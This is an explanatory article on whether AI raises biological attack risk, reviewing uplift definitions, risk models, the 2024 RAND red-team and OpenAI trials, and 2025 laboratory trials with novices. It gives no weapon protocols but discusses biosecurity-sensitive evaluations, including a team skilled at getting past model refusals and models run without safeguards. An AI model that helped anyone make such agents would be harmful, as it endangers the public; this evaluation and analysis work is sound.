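# Do experts disagree about whether AI raises the risk of biological attack, or only about how much?

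## What is biological uplift, and what can experts disagree about?

A biological attack is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to do harm. Such attacks have been rare. States restricted the weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the usual explanation for why no terrorist has caused an epidemic is that the work is technically difficult, which is also part of why few people attempt it. AI might make the work easier. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain research papers, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed. That could help someone who otherwise could not carry out an attack. It could also make a capable person faster or more ambitious, as could the specialized AI models that biologists use to design proteins and genetic sequences. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the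 Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) distinguishes the worry that more people might acquire existing skills from the worry that the most skilled people might do what nobody can do now.

Researchers have argued over these worries since at least 2023. They disagree partly about facts, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same word to mean different things.

### Uplift and the internet baseline

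*Biological uplift* is how much better a person performs tasks relevant to making or using a biological weapon with access to AI than without it. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, small groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how one might cause a pandemic, and the organizers concluded that such models would put the means to do so within reach of people with little laboratory training. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out that the exercise lacked a comparison with how far the same students would have got using a search engine. Later studies have mostly compared a group using AI and the internet with a group using the internet alone.

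AI's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds beyond what the internet, books and other existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for assessing this risk in models that anyone can download, and finds that past studies disagreed partly because each implicitly analyzed a different piece of the problem. The size of the marginal risk depends on what counts as an existing tool. A new model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine, but next to nothing compared with a similar model that anybody can already download.

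Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If a person could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign, because AI has made an incapable person capable. The ratio is simple but easy to misread, because a rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same figure as a rise from 10 percent to 50 percent, which few governments would find equally worrying.

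Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the main usages. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, have applied it to any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a similar focus but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it to mean a change in a model's own performance from one version to the next.

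People who share a definition may still measure different things. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which appears in written plans and answers, from "real uplift", which appears at the laboratory bench. In its pilot study, researchers watched subjects attempt a common but complex procedure in a working laboratory, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with the internet alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that ethics, law and treaties rule out such trials with actual weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. It is uncertain how well success at a harmless task predicts success at a dangerous one.

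### From intention to harm

A biological attack requires somebody to want to do harm, learn how, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it. Peppin and colleagues divide this process into more steps and place access to information near the start. As of late 2024, they knew of no empirical study linking better information to success at the later steps.

Help with one step toward an attack makes no difference to someone who would have completed that step anyway or who fails at a later one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and, by an estimate that Righetti cites, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but it failed several times to make biological agents and turned to a chemical one.

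When no link is completely closed, help with one link raises the chance of the whole attack. If an attacker has a one in ten chance at each of four links after intent (knowledge, materials, production, release), and the four are independent, the attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. AI that makes the knowledge link certain raises this to once in 1,000. A skeptic can stress that the attack is still very unlikely, and an alarmed expert can stress that it has become ten times more likely, without either being wrong. If the same AI also doubled the chance at the production link, the attack would succeed once in 500 attempts, because gains at separate links multiply. Experts whom Righetti interviewed made a similar point when they compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where no single slice stops everyone and losing several at once is much worse than losing one.

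A chain of this kind can understate the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a wide gap between large uplift in information and low, uncertain uplift over the full chain. But it adds that some links offer alternative routes, and an attacker needs only one of them to work, so a bottleneck protects less than simple multiplication suggests. Time also matters. Righetti estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the effort required. If that is roughly right, AI that only saves time would still let some people finish who would otherwise have quit.

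### What the risk consists of

The simplest model of the danger has three factors:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance of success × harm if they succeed

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. A 1 percent yearly chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies.

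Righetti splits the three factors into six and applies them to one narrow scenario, in which at most five people cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He then imagines a future AI system that enables an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus in a laboratory, and helps them draw up a workable plan. With no new safeguards, his estimate of the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. His 90 percent credible interval for the 14,000 figure, the range he considers plausible given his assumptions, runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

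There are decent data on how many people hold the relevant degrees and have enough money, and on how many people pandemics kill. The range is wide because the evidence is poor on how many could succeed in the laboratory, how many would ever want to try, and how likely a release is to spread. Experiments with volunteers can improve only some of these estimates. They cannot measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, and Righetti's AI scenario changes that number too, doubling the share who would try among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, goes further and suggests that the perception of what AI can do may drive the risk more than its actual capability does. On that view, AI could make attacks more frequent without making any attacker more competent.

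### Three levels and three claims

AI may therefore affect a person's performance on a task, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the expected harm. Benchmarks and trials measure only task performance. Estimates of the other two rest on assumptions about the chain and about attackers, as do the capability thresholds at which companies have promised stronger safeguards.

At each level, one can ask whether AI has an effect, how large it is, when it arrives and for whom. The answers to the first three questions can reverse depending on who is using the AI. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain information and help with troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and laboratory skill still holds them back. Organized groups can pool skills and act on the same information. A trained biologist is more likely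 to gain speed and breadth than new basic competence. Someone with a little university biology may gain more than a complete novice, because that person can ask better questions and judge the answers. State programs may gain little relative to their already high capability, but their specialists, private data and advanced facilities could make a modest gain matter more in absolute terms.

Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or people with existing expertise. One reason to care about less expert people is that there are far more of them. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and the money to equip themselves, while some 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

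An expert can accept that AI improves task performance but deny that it raises expected harm. Suppose a virologist and a forecaster both accept the result of a trial in which novices with AI scored twice as well on a written planning task as novices with the internet alone. The virologist believes that every novice would still fail in the lab for lack of tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice and not from written instructions), so the chance of success is zero with or without AI and expected harm does not change. The forecaster believes that one novice in 10,000 would succeed without AI, and that better planning doubles that chance.

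The virologist's argument supports "no effect" only if "every" is literally true, so "very unlikely" is not enough. If she concedes that one novice in a million might succeed, and that better planning would help that one, she is disputing only how much AI raises the risk, unless she has other grounds for denying any increase. She could argue, for instance, that AI helps defenders, through better detection and faster vaccines, at least as much as it helps attackers.

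The *existence claim* is that AI access raises the chance of a serious biological attack at all. A *magnitude claim* is about how much AI access raises that chance, and a *timing claim* is about when AI raises, or will raise, it by a given amount. The chance of a serious attack depends on both how many people try and how often they succeed. People set different thresholds for "serious". Righetti considers epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* uses a threshold of more than 100,000 deaths.

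Public statements often combine these claims. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70 percent of them believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. "Increases" is an existence claim, "meaningfully" suggests a magnitude, and "or will within two to three years" is about timing. The 70 percent would include both a respondent who thinks AI already meaningfully increases the risk and one who doesn't expect it to until 2028.

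Other statements are narrower than they sound. Chan and colleagues write that AI uplift exists, but mainly for digital rather than physical tasks. This is a claim about task performance, and the existence claim does not follow from it alone. Anthropic made a similarly limited claim in September 2026, after disrupting five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern evade its access controls, but expressly not as evidence that biological threats with help from Claude were imminent. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, makes a claim about timing, that the danger lies ahead and there is still time to build defenses.

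### Who takes part

No profession knows all the factors. Virologists can judge how hard the laboratory work is. Historians of weapons programs study why well-funded efforts failed, and biosecurity analysts study attackers, materials and defenses together. AI evaluators design tests of what models can do and how much they help people. Forecasters estimate the probability of events for which there is almost no record, often without special training in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters. Righetti notes that security agencies may hold private data on how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

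Experts who approach the problem from such different backgrounds are likely to disagree. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one contributor remarked that the security community seemed to agree on the risk more than biologists did, including those who build biological AI models or have worked in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological materials. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because security analysts study people who want to do harm, while biologists are used to seeing experiments fail. People with laboratory experience also disagree among themselves. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory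 work and warn their own profession against relying on attackers' inexperience.

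## Did the 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI show that there is no uplift?

Neither study showed that there is no uplift. Each compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. The studies had so few participants that their results are consistent with AI giving either no help or a moderate amount. They do count against some of the larger claims people made in 2023.

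### The classroom exercise that raised the alarm

Much of the early alarm came from the MIT exercise described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). "Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Three groups of three or four students worked for one hour, each group sharing a computer with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and several other chatbots. In that time the chatbots named viruses of concern, directed the students to published methods and answered questions about supplies.

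Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified such agents. They conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert to causing a pandemic, but attributed this mostly to limited public knowledge of which viruses would cause one, and much less to weakness in the models. They acknowledged that the work was a "qualitative classroom exercise", that they kept no detailed records, and that the students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics.

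The exercise had no internet-only group, as Peppin and colleagues later objected. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so it is hard to say how much of what they learned came from the chatbots. In the same month, Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, called it an open question whether language models at the time taught dual-use topics better than a search engine did. He suggested that they might, because a chatbot can combine many sources, explain things at a beginner's level and bring up things the user did not know to ask about.

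### RAND's red-team study

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. It reports a red-team study, in which people played attackers and judges scored the plans they produced. The teams worked on four invented scenarios, whose attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and a language model, each with a different model that RAND identified only as LLM A or LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

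Forty-five researchers took part in the study, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They formed 15 teams of three. The main comparison covers 12 of those teams, or 36 people, which is why some accounts give 36 participants and others 45. The other three teams had different backgrounds, and Mouton and colleagues analyzed them separately. The 36 were not novices. The recommended mix for a team was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models.

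Eight judges scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 1 meant a wholly unworkable plan and a 9 a flawless one. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as "untenable", 4 to 6 as "problematic" and 7 to 9 as "satisfactory". The judges first scored each plan alone, then met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers explain themselves, and gave final scores. The researchers combined the two kinds of score into one:

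viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalizes lopsided plans, because an attack needs both halves of the plan to work. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

| Average score of the four teams in each group | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability |
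|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on viability than the internet-only teams, with a p-value of 0.87. Teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, with a p-value of 0.25. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05, and both of these were well above that. Taken together, the eight teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the four without one (p = 0.64).

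The judges did not rate any plan as satisfactory, with or without AI. The best of the 12 scored 5.11.

In the table, teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility than teams without AI, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Mouton and colleagues thought that chance might explain it. They had tested two models on two kinds of feasibility, and the AI teams scored higher in only this one of the four comparisons. Nothing the model told the teams in the chat logs clearly accounted for the advantage.

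The logs and interviews help explain why the models were of so little use. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more, but teams had to check its answers, and one team thought it might even have slowed them down. Refusals can make a model unhelpful even when it could have given useful answers, so the null result partly reflects the models' safeguards. Mouton and colleagues say they did not test models without guardrails or models retrained for the purpose.

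Two of the three extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had access to a model, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, third from last and last among the 15 teams. The third team knew language models very well, including how to get past their refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all. On the biological side, its score seemed to come mainly from diligent reading of published research. The researchers checked the logs and found that the team had not used its expertise to get dangerous help from the model. Its score was also a little high, because only four judges marked the plan and it skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

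These three teams worked on the same scenario, and their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. An average difference of 0.22 is tiny compared with that range. Mouton and colleagues inferred that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI. They also acknowledged that this variation made the study less sensitive. A modest benefit from AI is hard to detect when teams differ so much for other reasons.

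### OpenAI's early-warning study

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) at the end of the same month. It describes a randomized controlled trial, which compared the results of people assigned by chance to work with or without AI. The 100 participants each worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

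Each participant answered five written questions, one for each stage from the first idea to release, in a session of up to five hours. Each question concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Experts from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. They scored accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps) and completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) from 1 to 10.

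| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant by the test OpenAI used. People with GPT-4 also did not finish faster or find the questions easier, and answers in both groups scored low for innovation.

The biologists and the students used different versions of the model, so the table is not good evidence that AI helps experts more than beginners. The biologists had a special research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and some of them spent a lot of time struggling with its safeguards. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. The gain in completeness may partly reflect longer answers, since language models write at length, while a person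 searching the web may find a detail and not write it down.

Other features of the design could have hidden some of the benefit. GPT-4 could not browse the web or use data analysis tools. Participants in the AI group were free to ignore it, and a few did. OpenAI defended giving them that choice by arguing that real attackers might also underrate the tool.

OpenAI summarized its finding as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The experts' average gain was 0.88 points, but that figure came from a sample of 50 people, and the true gain could be larger or smaller. A claim of "at most" therefore has to be based on the top of the plausible range, not on the average.

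OpenAI called the study an early warning system because it wanted a "tripwire", a test that would signal the need for caution and further testing of a model. Such a test has to detect danger when it is present, but doesn't need to measure it. The company pointed out that the usual statistical methods aim to prevent false alarms, whereas missing a real danger here could do far more harm. It still used such a method, and critics soon objected.

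### The argument over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI tested each measure separately for each question and each group of participants. Even if AI made no difference, about one in twenty such tests would come out significant at the 0.05 level. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value would have to fall below 0.005 to count as significant. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed the correction, the difference would have been statistically significant.

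Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought this footnote revealed the problem with OpenAI's analysis. The correction is meant for studies in which researchers test many relationships without a clear prior hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate, and a single test would have answered it. In his view, the company had hidden a significant result, probably by accident.

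Marcus is persuasive on this point. OpenAI measured five outcomes, so some caution was reasonable, but accuracy was the natural one to put first. Still, a single significant result in a small study is weak evidence. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that a significant effect in a small study is more likely to be a false positive and, if real, is probably exaggerated. Marcus himself wanted a larger group of experts and one test, specified in advance.

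Two of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on one of the five questions, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 passed, meaning they scored at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's threshold for concern, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. But these numbers are very small. If AI made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to pass anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. He also observed that on each of the five questions, more experts passed with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to flipping a coin five times and getting tails each time, which happens once in 32 tries. But the five results are not independent, as coin flips are, because the same 50 people answered every question. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to come out ahead on all five.

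### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so a high p-value cannot show that there is none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. How informative such a result is depends on the study's *power*, the probability that it will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists.

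Here is an invented example. Suppose that AI truly raises people's scores by 1 point on a 10-point scale, and that scores also vary from person to person with a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average) of 2 points. A researcher puts 25 people in each group, as OpenAI did.

Because people vary, if the researcher repeated the experiment many times, the difference between the two averages would sometimes be 0.3 points and sometimes 1.8, even though the true effect is 1 point. With 25 people in each group, the difference has to reach about 1.14 points to count as significant, which is more than the true effect. The study has a power of about 40 percent, which means that in about six cases out of ten the researcher would report no significant difference, although AI helped.

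If the researcher used a stricter threshold to correct for ten tests, as OpenAI did for its own, the chance of detecting the same 1-point gain would drop to about 13 percent.

The remedy is a larger study. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard formula, which for a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 80 percent comes to

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the true difference divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. In the example d is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, and the answer is 63 people per group. *Accuracy when inferential statistics are used as measurement tools* starts from nearly the same case, with averages of 10 and 11 and a standard deviation of 2, and arrives at 64. OpenAI had 25 per group and said openly that it could detect only very large effects.

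Even 80 percent is just a convention. Naqvi and colleagues trace it to the psychologist and statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as roughly four times as serious as a missed effect and offered this as a reasonable default for behavioral research. Someone testing whether AI helps with biological weapons might well consider a missed effect more serious than a false alarm, and would then need even more participants.

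### What the studies make unlikely

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that both organizations had overstated their findings. He said RAND had concluded that chatbots do not make a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state groups more likely. But the study had measured the quality of plans, and an attack takes much more than a plan. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) likewise presented existing models as incapable of helping. Mouton and colleagues are more careful in the full report, where they write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

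Walsh made several other criticisms. With more participants, the same differences in score might have been statistically significant. Reducing a long written plan to a number hides why it would fail, since two plans with the same score may have very different flaws. OpenAI's grading was especially harsh, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones and could look like someone who knew nothing. RAND did not say which models it had tested, so nobody can check whether the result holds for others. Like the researchers, Walsh took the success of RAND's late-arriving team to suggest that the people on a team probably matter more than the chatbot.

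Most of his criticisms are fair, but his objection that OpenAI used only one threat scenario is weaker, because the company describes five tasks about different agents and processes.

The studies are still useful despite these criticisms, because a small study can have a good chance of detecting a large effect. In the invented example with 25 people in each group, suppose AI raises scores by 2 points instead of 1. The chance of a significant result is then about 93 percent. If the researcher still gets no significant result, a 2-point gain looks unlikely, but a 1-point gain remains quite possible.

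A similar calculation with RAND's actual scores gives a *confidence interval*, the range of effect sizes that remain plausible given the data. For the two models together, the scores of the 12 teams give a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5, and a satisfactory plan needed a 7. A gain of 0.8 would have moved the average plan from the border of "untenable" to the lower part of "problematic". The data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that these models could turn a typical team's failing plan into one that would probably work.

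The intervals are much wider for each model alone, because only four teams used each one. For LLM A, the interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of about 2. A 2-point gain would still be well short of the 3.5 points that the average team needed, but it would be a lot of help on a nine-point scale.

Mouton and colleagues at RAND wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point. By the same arithmetic, that is roughly the smallest difference in observed scores that would have counted as significant. If AI had truly improved plans by exactly 1 point, the observed difference would have fallen below that threshold about half the time, so the study would have had only about 50 percent power.

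To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers first have to decide how large an effect would matter. Halsey recommends making that choice in advance, then using an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect that large. In his example, a researcher comparing the heart rates of deer while walking and while rutting decides beforehand that a difference of less than 10 beats a minute is unimportant. The researcher can report that there is no meaningful difference if the whole confidence interval lies within 10 beats of zero, but the result is inconclusive if the interval extends beyond that.

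There was no agreed equivalent of the 10 beats for biological uplift. OpenAI said that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and that its 8-out-of-10 mark was only one possible threshold. This is a harder problem than sample size, because even with a thousand participants, OpenAI could have measured the gain in accuracy quite precisely and still not have known whether a gain of 0.88 points should worry anyone.

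### Existence, magnitude and the age of the models

No trial of this kind could refute the existence claim, because even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a serious attack would make it true. A study can show that an effect is probably smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero. Halsey notes that, outside of simple counts, effects are very rarely exactly zero. A skeptic who denies the existence claim needs a different argument, about the later steps of an attack or about defenses.

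The studies tested only written plans and answers, so they could not have shown that AI raises the risk of biological attack either, even if they had found large and statistically significant gains.

The studies are more informative about the size of any uplift, at least for written work. RAND's data make it unlikely that the models it tested, with their safeguards on, greatly improve attack plans. OpenAI's data suggest a modest gain for trained biologists who used a model without refusals. These findings are compatible. OpenAI suggested that the different model versions might partly explain the contrast, along with its larger sample, different scoring, shorter tasks and use of individuals instead of teams.

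Mouton and colleagues also judged that even the more troubling answers from their models generally matched what was already on the internet. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants could find with an ordinary search. Since bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, OpenAI reasoned that the bottleneck is probably laboratory access or expertise rather than information. These findings support a low estimate of the risk added by a chatbot that only supplies information, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk from a model that can make up for missing expertise, for example by working out why an experiment failed.

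Both studies are also old. OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and RAND used models that were available that summer. Newer models have long since surpassed all of them. Mouton and colleagues warned that this would limit their result. They found that planning an attack was beyond the abilities of the models they tested, but they did not measure how far beyond, and could not say whether the next generation would close the gap. By the end of 2025 RAND had published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), by different authors who were much more worried. Anyone who cites the 2024 studies as evidence about today's models therefore needs a separate reason to think that newer models help no more than GPT-4 did.

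## What have trials since 2025 found?

Trials since 2025 have found large gains from AI on written biology questions and small, uncertain gains at the laboratory bench. Biologists with doctorates write better plans with AI, although the plans in Anthropic's trials still contained mistakes that would have made them fail. In some of the newer trials, researchers tested people in a working laboratory, whereas in the 2024 studies they only graded what people wrote.

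### Novices in the laboratory

One of the laboratory studies, the pilot that compared ChatGPT o1 and the internet with the internet alone, had only ten participants. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, recruited employees who had never worked in a wet lab, put five in each group and gave each person up to two attempts at the three-day procedure. According to the person-by-person results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, three of the five with AI completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempts, the count was four with AI and three without. Counting only the people whose samples contained the intended product, it was three with AI and two without.

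Differences this small could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed on the first attempt, at least three of them would be in the AI group by chance about 26 percent of the time. Experts also helped anyone who was stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but some of its answers were so long that people lost time reading them.

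Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The other 76 had only the internet, and the study's network blocked AI tools.

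The participants worked on five harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each task, safety training and an inventory that included materials they did not need. They could try as often as they liked.

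The trial is more convincing than its predecessors because the scientists who judged the samples did not know who had used AI, and because the researchers registered their main measure of success before the participants started. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals probably mattered much less than in RAND's study.

| Share of participants who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
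|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. AI users did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The difference in growing cells was closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.059.

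These figures count 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended nearly all sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This is the clearest sign of a benefit in the trial's success rates, but it is one of several comparisons, and excluding the other 25 people weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

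AI was more consistently associated with partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. Participants who got further might have finished with more time, but the trial ended after eight weeks.

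### How one result supports two readings

Researchers call the uplift ratio a *risk ratio* when it compares success rates, and 1 still means no difference. For the three core tasks together, it was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6 percent of the internet-only group finished, the data are compatible with a true success rate with AI between about 1.6 and 17 percent.

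The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the main finding would have been that AI helped slightly.

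Both skeptics and people worried about AI can cite the best trial so far. It showed no effect, and the group with AI did worse on the main measure, but the uncertainty interval is wide enough that AI could have more than doubled the success rate.

To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a post hoc analysis. Ninety-five people succeeded at growing cells, so that task provides far more information about AI's effect than the nine completions of the core sequence. The researchers assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related but not identical, and that some people are better at laboratory work in general. Under these assumptions, the estimated risk ratio for a "typical" task of this kind is 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The probability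 that the ratio is above 1 is 85.5 percent.

Those are odds of about six to one that AI gave some benefit. Scientists usually want much better odds before announcing an effect, but someone worried about epidemics may consider six to one enough to act on.

The skeptic can also object to the statistical model. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model estimates 1.32 because it also draws on other results, some of them from much easier tasks. If help with easy tasks does not carry over to hard ones, that estimate is misleading. I think the objection has some force, but the progress through intermediate steps makes it less likely that AI had no effect at all.

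Both readers have to accept an upper limit on the effect, because the trial's statistical model gives only about a 2.5 percent chance that AI multiplied success on a typical task by more than 2.62. Claims that the chatbots of mid-2025 made the average novice five or ten times as likely to succeed in the lab fit these data badly. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

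This limit applies to the average novice, and an average can hide large differences between people. If AI enabled one more novice in a hundred to finish, that would be less than one extra person in a group of 77, which a trial of this size could not detect. Among the roughly 20 million people with science and engineering degrees in Righetti's earlier estimate, the same increase would mean 200,000 more people with the ability, although hardly any would want to use it for harm.

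In the internet-only group, five novices completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. That makes it hard to maintain that every novice would fail for lack of tacit knowledge, at least at tasks like these. More than half of the group managed to grow cells, a skill that people were thought to learn in person from someone else. These results give some support to Jia and colleagues' argument that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

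The 6.6 percent figure doesn't measure a novice's chance of making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The virus they made is also generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The original analysis seemed to favor a lack of hands-on skill as the reason novices fail, in which case better chatbots may not help them much. If they fail because the chatbot gave them bad advice, the next model could fix the problem.

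To assemble DNA, participants first had to work at a computer, choosing the right pieces from a list and a method that would join them. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 of the 56 (21 percent) succeeded, which suggested that most people knew what to do but failed to carry it out.

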